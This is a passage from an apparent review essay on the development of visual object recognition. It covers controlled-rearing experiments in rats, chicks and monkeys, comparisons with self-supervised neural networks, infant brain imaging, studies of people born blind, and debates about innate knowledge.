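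Even if people were born with perfect eyesight, they would still get plenty of views with little fine detail. Adults see most of any scene in their peripheral vision, and they also see objects at dusk and from across the room.

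## What happens when an animal's visual experience is altered?

In controlled rearing, researchers raise animals from birth and decide what they see. This lets researchers isolate the effects of visual experience, which head-camera recordings can't separate from the effects of a child's home, parents or own abilities. If two groups of animals watch films that differ only in the order of the frames, and their brains then develop differently, the frame order very probably caused the difference.

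In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein used this approach to study self-produced movement in ten pairs of kittens. One kitten of each pair walked around a drum in a harness, and its movements carried the other kitten in a small gondola. Both saw similar patterns, but only the walking kitten caused the patterns to change. The kittens that had walked later put out their paws as a surface came near and avoided an apparent drop. The passengers did neither until they had spent time moving freely in the light. Held and Hein tested whether kittens could guide their movements by sight, although people often cite the study as evidence that an animal must act in order to see. A passenger might still have recognised objects normally.

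Most of the experiments on recognition alter something else, the continuity of what an animal sees over time.

### Rats that watched films out of order

The slowness theories propose that brains learn invariance by linking views that arrive close together in time. If so, an animal that rarely sees continuous motion should develop less invariance. Matteucci and Zoccolan (2020), in *Unsupervised experience with temporal continuity of the visual environment is causally involved*, tested this prediction with 18 rats. From the age of 14 to 60 days, the rats watched films for four hours a day and otherwise lived in darkness. Eight rats saw natural films, and ten saw films with shuffled frames. Each shuffled frame was still a natural image, but edges no longer moved smoothly.

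The researchers then recorded from neurons in the primary visual cortex. A simple cell there responds to an edge of a certain orientation in one place, while a complex cell responds to it in any of several neighbouring places. The rats that had seen shuffled films had normal simple cells but considerably fewer complex cells, and those complex cells were worse at signalling an edge's orientation regardless of its position.

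Földiák's trace rule predicts this pattern, because it requires smoothly moving edges to produce invariance to position. Learning to respond to an edge in one place requires only still images, which both groups had. The simple cells were healthy, so it is unlikely that the shuffled films simply damaged the rats' vision, for instance by flickering, though flicker could conceivably harm only complex cells.

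Cats raised in strobe light provide a partial parallel, because the flashes remove normal motion and leave a series of still scenes. According to *A Structured Model of Video Reproduces Primary Visual Cortical Organisation*, the parts of the visual field to which their simple cells responded were wider than normal but otherwise had the usual structure. A higher brain area that processes motion was more severely affected. *Development of visual motion integration involves coordination of multiple cortical stages* describes a loss of direction selectivity there, meaning that neurons no longer responded most strongly to movement in one direction.

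The rats shown shuffled films still had some complex cells, and some of the wiring for these may form without learning. *Slow Feature Analysis on Retinal Waves Leads to V1 Complex Cells* suggests another source, the waves of spontaneous activity that sweep across the retina before the eyes open. These waves are continuous in time, and a slowness learner trained on simulated waves developed units like complex cells. A rat could therefore have learned some position invariance from retinal waves before it saw its first film.

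Matteucci, Piasini and Zoccolan (2024) explain in *Unsupervised learning of mid-level visual representations* that in many species, cells in the primary visual cortex already have preferred orientations when the eyes open. Experience sharpens and maintains these preferences, and can also bias them. Kittens that see only one orientation early in life end up with cells that favour it. *Premature vision drives aberrant development of response properties in primary visual cortex* reports that ferrets exposed to patterned images before the normal age developed abnormal responses. The effect of an experience can therefore depend on the state of the brain at the time, and comparing training images alone would miss this.

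Age seems to matter for the rats' result too. In *Unsupervised Temporal Contiguity Experience Does Not Break the Invariance of Orientation Selectivity* (2019), Crijns, Kaliukhovich and colleagues repeatedly showed eight adult rats stripes that changed width and orientation at the same moment. If the primary visual cortex still learned from timing, its neurons should have begun to confuse the two orientations when the width changed. They did not, although they responded to the change in orientation. Matteucci and colleagues suggest that this area learns such basic features early in life and then keeps them, which gives later stages of vision something stable to build on.

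### Chicks raised with fast and jumpy objects

Complex cells detect edges, but recognising a whole object, such as a cup, takes much more than that. Researchers have used chicks to study this ability. A newly hatched chick imprints on a conspicuous object it sees early on, becoming attached to it and staying close to it. Researchers can keep a chick in an automated chamber with a screen at each end and at first show it only one virtual object. They then show that object on one screen and a different object on the other, and measure how long the chick spends at each end to tell whether it recognises the object it imprinted on.

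Samantha and Justin Wood used this method to vary how the object moved. In a 2016 study, they raised chicks with objects that rotated at different speeds. The faster the object rotated, the less well the chicks recognized it from new viewpoints. In a 2018 study, some chicks saw an object that rotated smoothly and others saw one whose views changed abruptly. Matteucci and colleagues report that smooth motion produced more invariant recognition. The chicks therefore needed to see a collection of views that changed gradually and in a sensible order.

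In simulations by Aubret and colleagues, toys that turned faster helped a network learn categories but made it worse at recognising individual toys. The chicks' task was to recognise one individual object, so their results need not conflict with the simulations. The results may also differ because the training program paired consecutive views however different they were, while a brain may be able to link views only if they differ by a limited amount within a short time.

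The object's appearance matters as well as its motion. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports three experiments in which chicks recognised objects that had surfaces but failed with line drawings of the same objects. The difference remained when the virtual objects were shown through 360 degrees instead of 60. Line drawings preserve the outline, which adults can easily rely on, so continuous motion and a clear shape were not enough for the newborn chicks.

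Some recognition needs no earlier visual experience. *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem* reports an experiment in which chicks spent 24 hours in darkness with either smooth or bumpy objects, then saw both kinds for the first time. Of 103 chicks, 72 approached one or the other, and their choices indicated that they could relate what they saw to what they had touched. Telling smooth from bumpy is much simpler than recognising an object from behind, but the result is a reason not to assume that all of a chick's visual recognition depends on what it has seen before.

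### Swapping objects while the eyes move

Adult animals can recognise objects in different positions. If that ability depends on continuity, researchers should be able to break it by changing what an animal sees when its eyes move. In 2005, Cox and colleagues did this with people by replacing one object with another during a saccade, when vision is briefly suppressed. According to Matteucci and colleagues, people then began to treat the two objects as views of the same thing.

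Li and DiCarlo tested the same idea in macaques in 2008 and recorded from neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the pathway that recognises objects. In the experiment, as described in *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations*, an object appeared above or below the centre of the monkey's gaze, and the monkey looked towards it. At one position, the researchers always swapped the object for another during the eye movement. At the other, the object stayed the same, which allowed a comparison within the same animal.

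Suppose a neuron responds strongly to cups and weakly to shoes wherever they appear. In the altered world, a cup above the centre of gaze turns into a shoe by the time the monkey looks straight at it, and a shoe turns into a cup. If the brain links successive views, the neuron's response to the upper cup should weaken, becoming more like its response to the central shoe, and its response to the upper shoe should strengthen, becoming more like its response to the central cup. The neuron's preference for cups should therefore shrink or even reverse above the centre, but stay the same below it.

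Li and DiCarlo found that neurons lost some of their preference for one object over another at the swapped position, and some reversed it. In later work, published in 2010, they swapped objects as the objects changed size, and the neurons' preferences changed in the same way at the swapped size. Matteucci and colleagues report that these changes built up over a few hours and didn't depend on the size or timing of rewards. They also occurred when one object gradually morphed into another without any eye movement.

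The effect is specific to the altered position or size, so tiredness or a general loss of interest can't easily explain it. But the monkeys were not newborns, and their neurons already tolerated changes in position before the experiment. The results show that experience continues to adjust this tolerance, while the rat experiments provide better evidence that experience helps create it.

*Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity* linked the neural changes in monkeys to changes in people's object recognition. Its simulated neurons followed a rule that makes responses to successive images more alike. A simple readout of these neurons predicted how people's ability to tell objects apart changed after they saw image sequences like those shown to the monkeys. The prediction combines data from two species, but the result makes it more plausible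 that the monkeys' neural changes affect recognition.

Brains can evidently link views across a saccade, a fast movement of gaze, yet Schaumlöffel and colleagues' network learned better without pairs of frames that crossed saccades. The two results concern different pairs of views. The network paired a crop around the old point of gaze with a crop around the new one, and those crops might show a cup and then a cat. A monkey that looks towards a cup sees it first out of the corner of its eye and then directly. A learner that paired these two views would link two views of the same cup, even though the monkey was fixating a different object before the saccade.

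Researchers still disagree about how smooth the sequence must be. Guy Wallis and colleagues showed people a face that turned its head while gradually changing into another person's, and people later tended to confuse the two. This happened only when the change was spatially smooth. In other studies, seeing views of an object close together in time, even in random order, improved recognition across rotations. Matteucci and colleagues suggest that the results may differ partly because some studies used faces and others used unfamiliar shapes. They conclude that closeness in time seems essential and that smoothness in space helps.

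### Monkeys that never saw a face

Researchers can also prevent an animal from seeing a whole category of things, such as faces. Adult macaques have several small patches of inferior temporal cortex that respond much more strongly to faces than to other things. In 2017, Arcaro and colleagues reported that macaques raised without seeing any faces did not develop these patches. Sugita had also raised monkeys without letting them see faces, in a study published in 2008, but those monkeys preferred pictures of faces when they first saw them. After the monkeys had seen either human or monkey faces, they became much better at telling apart faces of the kind they had seen.

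Both findings can be true because a preference for looking at faces doesn't require a patch of cortex specialised for them. A newborn monkey could have a rough tendency, controlled by another part of the brain, to look at anything with two dark spots above a third. If the monkey were raised normally, this tendency would give it thousands of views of faces, and the patches could form from those views. A monkey raised without seeing faces would still have the tendency but would lack the views needed to form the patches.

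This explanation doesn't resolve every disagreement. Arcaro and colleagues also tracked where their monkeys looked, and those raised without seeing faces showed no preference for them and often looked at hands instead. Hands were familiar to these monkeys and may have competed with the faces for their attention, whereas Sugita compared faces with other objects. A weak initial preference may also fade if an animal never sees a face. So the evidence that face patches need experience is stronger than the evidence that a preference for faces develops without it.

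Arcaro's result supports the claim that visual experience is necessary, but only for one category, faces, in one species of monkey. The monkeys saw no faces at all. A monkey that saw only photographs of faces might also develop face patches, so the experiment doesn't show that the views must be first-person or continuous.

### One object, seen from one side

Researchers can alter an animal's visual experience, but they usually don't know exactly what images it received, which makes the animal hard to compare with a neural network. A chick raised in a bare chamber is an exception. In 2013, Justin Wood raised chicks (35 in total, according to *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) with a single virtual object that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. After a week, he tested them with the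 object in its familiar range of views and in 11 new ranges, each time beside an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour.

Each chick had to choose between the object it had seen during its first week and an unfamiliar object shown in the pose its own object had held that week. This made the test hard because, on most trials, the wrong object matched the chick's past experience better, pixel by pixel, than the right one did. In *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021) report that the chicks still chose correctly on 69% of trials with new views of their object and 79% with the familiar view, where guessing would give 50%.

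Lee and colleagues then asked whether a network could learn as much from the same surroundings. They built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine and moved a virtual camera around it at random. For each of the four rearing conditions (two objects, each seen from the front or the side), they kept 10,000 images that contained the object. They trained convolutional networks on these images alone, without labels. Some networks learned to reconstruct each image, and others used SimCLR or a related method, BYOL.

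The next test was whether a linear probe could tell the chick's object from the other one in views it had not trained on. With labelled images from 10 of the 12 ranges of views, all the methods matched or beat the chicks. With labels from only one or two ranges, SimCLR and BYOL still did about as well as the chicks. A network trained on ImageNet's millions of labelled photographs beat the chicks by only 4.9 points in the hardest version, so the small networks had learned a surprising amount from a single object.

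These networks relied on artificial crops and recolouring, which chicks don't experience. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) trained vision transformers without these alterations, to match each frame with the two that followed it. Vision transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about the layout of images than convolutional networks do. The training loss is InfoNCE with two matching frames instead of one, so the numerator adds the scores of both later frames.

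At ten frames a second, the object turns about 4 degrees between the first and last of the three frames. Each network went through 80,000 images from one chamber 100 times. The images amount to a little over two hours of simulated experience. Probes on these networks did at least as well as the chicks when given labels from 11 of the 12 ranges, and about as well when given labels from one. A transformer trained by masked prediction also succeeded. The smallest transformer, with a single layer, did worse than the larger ones.

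Pandey and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose learner can recognize objects much as an animal does if it receives the animal's views. In their 2024 study, networks that use time as a learning signal also tended to succeed and fail on the same views as chicks, which is a stricter test than matching an average score. The learner's design still mattered, since convolutional networks in the 2023 study scored 7.3 points higher than transformers trained on the same objective.

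### Why an artificial chick fails the same test

Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*. They put artificial agents into the virtual chamber and let them decide where to go. After training, 87% of chicks but only 5% of the agents did reliably better than chance at recognising their object across new views. Another 21% of the agents reliably preferred the wrong object, the one in the familiar pose.

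The experiments differ in much more than whether the learner has a body:

| | Chicks | Transformers | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the views | The chick | A program that looks at the object | The agent |
| What drives learning | Imprinting and whatever else is in a chick's brain | Matching frames close in time | Rewards for novel images |
| Visual network | A chick's visual system | 1 to 9 transformer layers | 2 convolutional layers |
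| Labelled images of both objects | None | From 1 or 11 of the 12 ranges of views | None |
| Score | Time spent near the object | Accuracy of a linear probe | Time spent near the object |

The labels probably explain much of the disagreement. A transformer in these experiments never saw the second object during training, but the probe was then trained on labeled images of both objects. If the network represents an object's identity in some of its numbers and its pose in others, the probe can learn from the labels to use the numbers for identity and ignore those for pose. A chick gets no labels. If it compares images by their overall similarity, the familiar pose may outweigh the object's identity and lead the chick to approach the wrong object.

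Pandey and colleagues' plots suggest that their networks represent both the object's identity and the viewing position. The probe can therefore succeed on a representation that isn't strictly invariant.

The training objective also didn't require that kind of invariance. Because the network saw only one object in training, the negatives were other views of the same object. The network learned to bring together representations of views a few tenths of a second apart, but also to push apart those of views from different moments, including views of opposite ends of the object's 60-degree swing. It got no direct practice at telling one object from another. Its representations still separated two objects impressively well, but it is not surprising that a probe needed labels to find the difference.

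Pandey and colleagues also tested a readout without labels. They froze each transformer and trained a second network to reconstruct the chick's object from the transformer's representations, using the same images of one object from one range. Then they showed this second network both objects and counted the one it reconstructed with less error as its choice. It chose correctly 62.1% of the time, while the chicks averaged about 70% over all 12 ranges. Guessing would score 50%, so the model's advantage over guessing was roughly three fifths of the chicks'. This result is a better estimate of how much the model learned by itself than the probe's score is.

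Another 2021 paper gives a different way to turn representations into choices. Lee, Pak and Wood (2021), in *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks*, averaged the representations of a chick's familiar views to make a prototype. If $D_+$ is the distance from the prototype to the right object and $D_-$ the distance to the wrong one, their model chooses correctly with probability

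$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\gamma (D_+ - D_-)}}$$

where γ sets how strongly distance influences the choice. If the familiar pose brings the wrong object closer, $D_+$ is greater than $D_-$ and the model is wrong more than half the time, like the agents that preferred the wrong object. However, the researchers fitted the weights in the distance to the chicks' own choices, and they trained these networks on both objects from every range of views. Their model was therefore useful for comparing kinds of features, but it had far more help than a chick.

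Labels can't explain all of the agents' difficulty. An agent also had to develop a preference for its object and find its way to it. When the alternative was a blank screen, every chick spent most of its time beside its object (88% on average), but only 37% of the agents developed a reliable preference for theirs. An agent with no preference for either screen will fail the recognition test even if its visual network can tell the objects apart perfectly.

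But indifference is only part of the explanation, because even if all the agents that succeeded on new views came from the 37% that had imprinted, they would be only about one in seven of that group. The agents' rewards may have contributed. All three training methods rewarded images that were novel or hard to predict, which in a white room usually means the screen with a moving object. An agent can earn these rewards by approaching anything that resembles what was on the screen, without learning which object it is. Imprinting, by contrast, gives a chick a reason to stay close to one particular object.

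The agents also had to collect their own views, with no outside help to keep the object in sight if they spent their early training facing a white wall. Pandey and colleagues' program, by contrast, kept the object centred while moving its virtual camera to random places, then turned the camera in all directions for 9.5 seconds. Photographers and toddlers' hands similarly keep objects in view for other networks.

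Pak and colleagues attribute the agents' difficulty to the part that handles memory, decisions and action. They argue that the visual part should be good enough because other convolutional networks have learned view-invariant features in the same chambers. But the successful networks had at least 10 layers, compared with 2 in the agents, and were trained specifically to build visual representations. Pandey and colleagues' weaker result with a one-layer transformer is another hint that depth matters. Putting one of the successful networks inside an agent would be a fairer test of whether the difficulty lies in seeing or in acting.

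The chicks may also have had an advantage during the test. Pak and colleagues stopped the agents' learning before testing them, to imitate the end of the period in which chicks imprint. But a chick that no longer forms new attachments may still learn about what it sees. Each chick went through hundreds of trials with both objects in view, and Li and DiCarlo found that visual neurons in monkeys can change within hours. Some of the chicks' success could therefore come from learning during the test, which the agents could not do.

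The experiments indicate that a chick's surroundings contain enough information for a general learner to represent objects usefully. The transformers' representations distinguish the two objects, but only the chicks clearly use this distinction, so the experiments don't yet show that a general learner can use the information as a chick does.

### From chicks to children

The role of continuity is the finding most likely to hold for children. Altering continuity during development changed rats' neurons and chicks' recognition, and adult monkeys and people responded in similar ways when objects changed identity, so it would be surprising if human infants were an exception. *The Temporal Scaffolding of Sensory Organization* notes that infants use regularities in time from an early age, but that their vision develops quickly and newborns are hard to test, so it is hard to tell which visual skills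 come first and which cause others. Studies of people who gain sight late can partly fill this gap, and are discussed with the evidence on what is innate.

How much experience a child needs is harder to infer. A chick can walk on its first day and get views from all over its chamber, while a newborn child depends on other people to move her. Imprinting is also a specialised kind of learning that helps a chick find its mother, and it may have its own mechanism for recognising one object very quickly. Pandey and colleagues argue that birds and mammals have similar sensory circuits, though these form clusters in birds and layers in mammals. They say the inference from chicks to people depends on that similarity.

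The tests also cover only a small part of what it takes to have a concept. The matched experiments on chicks and networks all used the same two virtual objects. A chick that recognises its object from behind has recognised an individual object, as a child does when she recognises her own cup after someone turns it round. None of these experiments tested whether a chick raised with one cup would treat a different cup as the same kind of thing.

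## How much is built in rather than learned?

Every learner described so far began with something that its views did not supply. Földiák's model neurons kept a trace of their recent activity from the start, and a newly hatched chick is ready to follow a conspicuous object. A child must also start with something, and "innate" could refer to any of these:

- Concepts. A child born with a concept of faces would group them together, and apart from other things, before seeing any.
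- Attentional preferences. A newborn might look longer at some patterns than at others without treating them as a kind of thing.
- Architecture. Genes might determine roughly which parts of the brain connect to which, but not what those parts come to represent.
- Learning rules and readouts. A learning rule determines how experience changes the connections. A readout is a procedure that turns a representation into a judgement or an action.

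If a child has an innate preference for looking at faces, a camera she wears will record more of them, so a network trained on the video benefits from the preference without having it. The video doesn't supply any innate concepts or learning rules the child has, and without them the network might fail to learn what she learns from the same views.

### Core knowledge and the case for learning

The developmental psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Susan Carey argue that infants are born with a few systems of "core knowledge", which represent things such as objects, agents, places and number. According to Spelke, the system for objects assumes that an object moves as a connected whole, follows a continuous path, and affects another object only by touching it. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), Carey argues that people build most of their later concepts on these systems, partly with the help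 of language, and neither she nor Spelke claims that anyone is born with the concept of a cup.

Their best evidence comes from how long infants look at things. In 1983, Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod moving back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. Once the infants lost interest, the researchers removed the block and showed them either a whole rod or two pieces with a gap between them. The infants looked longer at the two pieces, which suggests that the pieces surprised them and that they had seen the moving ends as parts of one object. In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman found that five-month-olds looked longer when a rotating screen seemed to pass through the place where a hidden box stood.

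The strongest argument for core knowledge, Spelke and Carey's position, is that it explains why a learner would represent an object while it is hidden. A hidden box adds nothing to the image, so a learner that only records which patterns of light occur together has no obvious reason to represent it, whereas one that already divides the scene into lasting objects does. Core knowledge also explains why infants in very different homes come to expect much the same of objects.

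However, four-month-olds may have learned this ability from four months of looking at moving objects. When Alan Slater and colleagues repeated the rod experiment with newborns in 1990, the newborns looked longer at the whole rod, as if they had seen two separate pieces before. In 2006, Eloisa Valenza and colleagues found that newborns did treat the ends as one rod when the rod jumped between positions instead of gliding. Newborns may therefore have the ability but need a kind of motion that their immature vision can follow. Only evidence from newborns can show that the ability is innate, and that evidence is much less consistent than the evidence from four-month-olds.

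Linda Smith and Lauren Slone's *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* emphasises how much structure a child's experience already has. Infants see a few faces and objects very often, and toddlers hold things close and turn them round. If biology and parenting structure experience this well, the learner may need less built-in knowledge.

Orhan and Lake add that nobody can tell what is unlearnable without training a powerful general learner on realistic data. They chose vision transformers partly because these have very little built in. The networks are built to combine simple features into complex ones and to treat every patch of an image alike, but they must learn which patches are next to each other. Trained on Sam's video, they learned to locate objects roughly and to place many related categories close together. Orhan and Lake therefore suggest that such learning may not require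 an innate ability to separate objects from their surroundings or an innate bias to group things by kind.

A network that succeeds without a built-in bias shows that the bias is unnecessary, but children may still have it. Orhan and Lake point out that gradient descent, the method that trains their networks, is biologically implausible. If brains have to use a weaker method, children may need more innate help than the networks did. On the other hand, children can choose actions that help them learn, while the networks were passive, so the experiment might also underestimate what experience can teach. Because the networks separated objects from backgrounds imperfectly, Orhan and Lake leave open whether more video would be enough or whether learners need a stronger bias towards objects.

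### Newborns and faces

Face perception is a better test of what is present at birth, because researchers have studied it within the first hour of life. In an experiment published in 1991, Mark Johnson and colleagues slowly moved simple patterns across newborns' field of view. The infants turned their eyes further to follow a schematic face than a scrambled version of the same features.

Johnson and John Morton proposed two mechanisms to explain why newborns follow face-like patterns. Conspec, which they thought depended mainly on structures beneath the cortex, turns a newborn's gaze towards patterns arranged like two eyes and a mouth. Conlern, in the cortex, learns what faces look like from the faces the infant then sees. The tendency to follow face-like patterns declines in the second month, which fits Conlern taking over from Conspec.

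These infants had seen very little before the test, so the results make it very unlikely that newborns start with no visual preferences. The results are much weaker evidence for an innate concept of a face. In later experiments, newborns also preferred patterns with more elements in the upper half, even when the patterns didn't look like faces. A bias towards top-heavy patterns would be enough to direct a newborn's gaze to faces, because few other top-heavy things are so often close to her.

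### Category areas in the first months

In adults, some areas of the visual cortex respond much more strongly to one category than to others: the fusiform face area to faces, the parahippocampal place area to scenes, and the extrastriate body area to bodies. These areas are in nearly the same place in everyone. To find out how early in life these selective responses appear, Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2022, *Selective responses to faces, scenes, and bodies in the ventral visual pathway*) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity.

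The researchers showed infants aged two to nine months short videos of faces, bodies, toys and natural scenes. Awake infants rarely lie still, and only 52 of the 87 recruits provided usable data. The main analysis used about 20 infants scanned with a new, more sensitive head coil. The researchers looked at the places where adults usually have areas that respond most to faces, bodies or scenes. In each place, they used part of an infant's data to pick the 5% of points whose response to the expected category most exceeded their response to toys. They then measured those points' responses in the rest of the data, to avoid mistaking random noise for a real difference. In all three areas, the expected category produced a significantly stronger response than each of the other three categories.

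An earlier study of six infants, *Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants*, found no region that responded more to faces or scenes than to objects. Kosakowski and colleagues analysed other recordings made with the older coil and also found none, so poorer data probably explain the difference.

These results count against the idea that category areas need years of experience, and against a version of the protomap hypothesis in which the cortex starts with preferences only for simple properties. Faces are rounded, have a lot of coarse structure, and tend to be at the centre of gaze. Neurons that prefer those properties would often be active together, and experience could gradually turn them into a face area. In this experiment, though, the toys and a swirling background pattern had the most curved and coarse structure, yet the face area responded more to faces than to either.

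The evidence for the scene area is weaker. The area responded more strongly to scenes than to faces, bodies or objects, but it responded about as strongly to the swirling pattern as to scenes, and the researchers can't explain why.

None of this shows that the preferences are innate. Kosakowski and colleagues note that a five-month-old has had hundreds of hours of visual experience, and that the preferences could still have developed from a protomap if a few months are enough. Their later analysis, *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy* (2024), combined recordings from both coils and found face selectivity even in the group aged two to five months. It appeared in the fusiform face area and in two regions that also process social information, one of them in the prefrontal cortex. By contrast, *The emergence of visual category representations in infants’ brains* used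 electrical recordings from the scalp and found face responses only after four months of age. The findings are compatible if infants aged four months or more produced much of the effect in the fMRI group, or if scalp electrodes miss weak signals from deeper in the brain.

O’Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) tested younger infants and more categories in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*. They obtained usable scans from 101 infants at about two months and 44 at about nine months. The infants saw three pictures from each of 12 categories, including cats, crabs, trees, towels and shopping trolleys. The researchers used representational similarity analysis to test whether pictures from the same category produced similar patterns of brain activity.

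They did, even at two months, in the high-level region that includes the face and scene areas. The result held after the researchers accounted for the pictured objects' size, elongation, colour and compactness. The region also distinguished living from non-living things, but the match to that distinction rose from 0.20 at two months to 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults.

The signal at two months was faint. Correlations between the activity patterns of individual pairs of infants ranged from −1 to 1, and the averages over thousands of pairs were all within 0.01 of zero in this region. Accounting for four properties also doesn't remove every simple resemblance. A cat and a squirrel could look alike to an infant because both have fur and rounded outlines, even if the infant doesn't know that either is alive.

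Still, few two-month-olds can have seen many crabs or supermarket shelves, so they probably didn't learn these categories one by one from examples. They may instead rely on general visual features that separate many categories, including unfamiliar ones. O'Doherty and colleagues leave open whether infants learn these features within two months or are born with them. They doubt that experience alone explains the features, because vision is so blurred and colourless at that age.

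Their data rule out the simple account that the visual cortex matures one stage after another. A region on the side of the brain that responds to objects in adults showed no category structure at two or nine months, even though it comes earlier in the processing sequence. The signal there was about as good as elsewhere, so poor measurement is an unlikely explanation.

*The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy* reports that infants aged two to nine months have scene-selective brain regions before they have experience finding their own way around. Infants who can't crawl still see rooms go by when somebody carries them, so the finding shows that these regions can develop without active navigation, but not that they can develop without visual experience.

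### People who have never seen

People born blind provide a clearer test because they have no visual experience. Van den Hurk, Van Baelen and Op de Beeck (2017), in *Development of visual category selectivity in ventral visual cortex*, tested whether categories that have separate brain areas in sighted people also have them in blind people. They scanned 14 people born blind, who listened to natural sounds related to faces, bodies, scenes and objects, and 20 sighted people, who heard sounds and saw pictures. The layout of these areas was strikingly similar in the two groups. In the visual cortex, sounds produced stronger category selectivity in the blind participants than in the sighted ones, but weaker selectivity than pictures did in the sighted.

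Sounds such as laughter don't carry the shape of a face, so these responses might reflect what the listener knows about the source. Ratan Murty, Teng and colleagues used touch instead in *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face-selectivity* (2020). According to Discover's *Face Selectivity in the Blind Brain*, 15 people born blind and 15 sighted people felt 3D-printed faces and other objects on a turntable inside the scanner. The blind participants had face-selective responses in the usual part of the fusiform gyrus.

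Other researchers have trained blind people to recognise pictures of faces converted into sound. Arbel, Heimler and Amedi (2022), in *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, and Plaza, Renier and colleagues (2023), in *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind*, both found that after training, the fusiform gyrus responded more strongly to the faces than to other shapes.

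A face-selective area can therefore form in its usual place without visual experience. This also counts against the view that the area forms there only because people look straight at faces, since people born blind have no central vision. But the blind participants had touched faces, heard voices and dealt with people all their lives, so the experiments don't show that the area forms without any experience of people. Nancy Kanwisher, the senior researcher on the touch study, told MIT News that visual input probably still plays a role in sighted people.

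Ratan Murty and colleagues favour long-range connections, rather than vision, as the explanation for the area's position. A patch of cortex with good connections to regions that process social information would be a useful place to represent faces, whether the information comes by sight or by touch. *Category selectivity in human visual cortex* (2017), written by other researchers before the touch study, makes a similar argument. It proposes that these areas are best explained by the tasks they support, such as navigation and social life.

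Reading provides good evidence that a brain area's wiring can be in place before experience determines what the area represents. Writing is too recent for evolution to have produced a reading area, yet most readers have one in much the same place. Kosakowski and colleagues cite work in which the brain connections of children who couldn't yet read predicted where each child's reading area would later develop.

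The blind participants' results seem to conflict with those from the monkeys that lacked face patches after growing up without seeing faces. But the monkeys could see other things, such as hands, and these may have taken over the cortex that faces would have used. In a blind person, no sights compete for that cortex, and touch and hearing have decades to shape it.

### How a small bias can choose the lessons

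If newborns have preferences and wiring but no ready-made categories, a modest bias might be enough to lead them to the experience they need to learn those categories. Conspec is one example, because a newborn who turns towards faces gets views that she can use to learn to tell people apart. In *From Simple Innate Biases to Complex Visual Concepts* (2012), Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman showed that a computer model could learn about hands and gaze in this way.

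Learning to recognise hands from images alone is hard because they are small, change shape constantly, and often blend into whatever they are holding. Infants nevertheless learn to recognise them early, and later learn to follow where other people look.

Ullman and colleagues gave their model a detector for "mover events", in which a moving part of the image reaches a still part, which then moves or changes. When someone picks up a cup, for example, their hand reaches the cup and the cup then moves with it. The detector contains no description of a hand, but in everyday scenes it is usually hands that set other things in motion.

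The model learned from unlabelled video in several steps:

1. It collected the small image regions where mover events took place and followed the moving part for a short time, which gave it more views of the same hand.
2. It learned what these regions looked like, so that it could find hands that weren't moving anything.
3. It learned where hands tend to be in relation to the face and the rest of the body. This helped it find hands in unusual poses, which then served as new examples of what hands look like.
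4. It used the hands to learn about gaze. People usually look at an object as they pick it up, so at each mover event the direction from the face to the hand shows roughly where the person is looking. The model associated that direction with the appearance of the face.

After this training, the model could detect hands in complex natural scenes and estimate the direction of a person's gaze. Ullman and colleagues also tried selecting examples with other cues, but mover events worked better.

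A calculation with made-up numbers shows why a crude cue can be enough. Suppose 2% of the moving regions in a video are hands, and a detector that uses the cue responds to 10% of the hands and 0.1% of everything else. Out of 100,000 regions, it selects 200 of the 2,000 hands and 98 of the 98,000 other things. About two thirds of the selected regions are hands, up from 2% of all the regions. Missing 90% of the hands does little harm, because once the learner can recognize hands by their appearance, it can find the rest without the detector.

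In this intermediate position, innate structure and experience each have a specific role. The detector has no effect without video of people handling things, and in the researchers' comparisons the model learned less from the video without the detector. But the researchers assumed that the cue is innate and didn't test this, and infants might learn to notice such events. The cue also affects which moments the learner learns from, not where the camera points, so a child's recordings don't supply it to a network trained on them.

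### Networks before training

Researchers can test the effect of architecture directly by examining a network before it has learned anything. In *Face Detection in Untrained Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Seungdae Baek and colleagues found that some units in a network with random connections already responded more strongly to faces than to other objects. Layers of random filters respond to many combinations of simple features, and some of these combinations happen to be more common in faces. A face-selective response in a young infant could therefore arise without an innate picture of a face or any learning about faces.

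In *Wiring Up Vision* (2020), Franziska Geiger and colleagues measured how closely artificial neural networks match primates' visual areas and recognition behaviour. An untrained network with well-chosen random starting weights reached 54% of a fully trained network's score. With standard starting weights, a network reached around 80% of that score after about 2% of the usual training.

The starting connections were random, but the researchers drew them to match summary statistics of a trained network's connections. Evolution might similarly pass on the general pattern of connections that worked for earlier generations, without the details. So the 54% reflects a good summary of earlier learning as well as the effect of the architecture. Part of the score also comes from brain encoding scores, which can be high even for quite disorganised features.

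Tests that require no fitting show more clearly what training adds. O'Doherty and colleagues compared the infants' activity patterns with the older network AlexNet, before and after training. The untrained network matched early visual cortex better in infants than in adults, as expected if infants' brains depend more on their initial wiring. But the trained network was the better match at every age, including two months, even though it had learned from a large collection of photographs that no infant has seen. By two months, infants' brains must therefore already contain some features that the network gets only through training, but the comparison doesn't show whether the infants learned them.

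Orhan and Lake found something similar with categories. The photographs that an untrained network represented as most similar mostly shared an overall colour. They were often related in meaning only after the network was trained on Sam's video. Architecture seems to give a learner a useful set of features to start with, but not human-like groupings.

### Is the readout a kind of knowledge?

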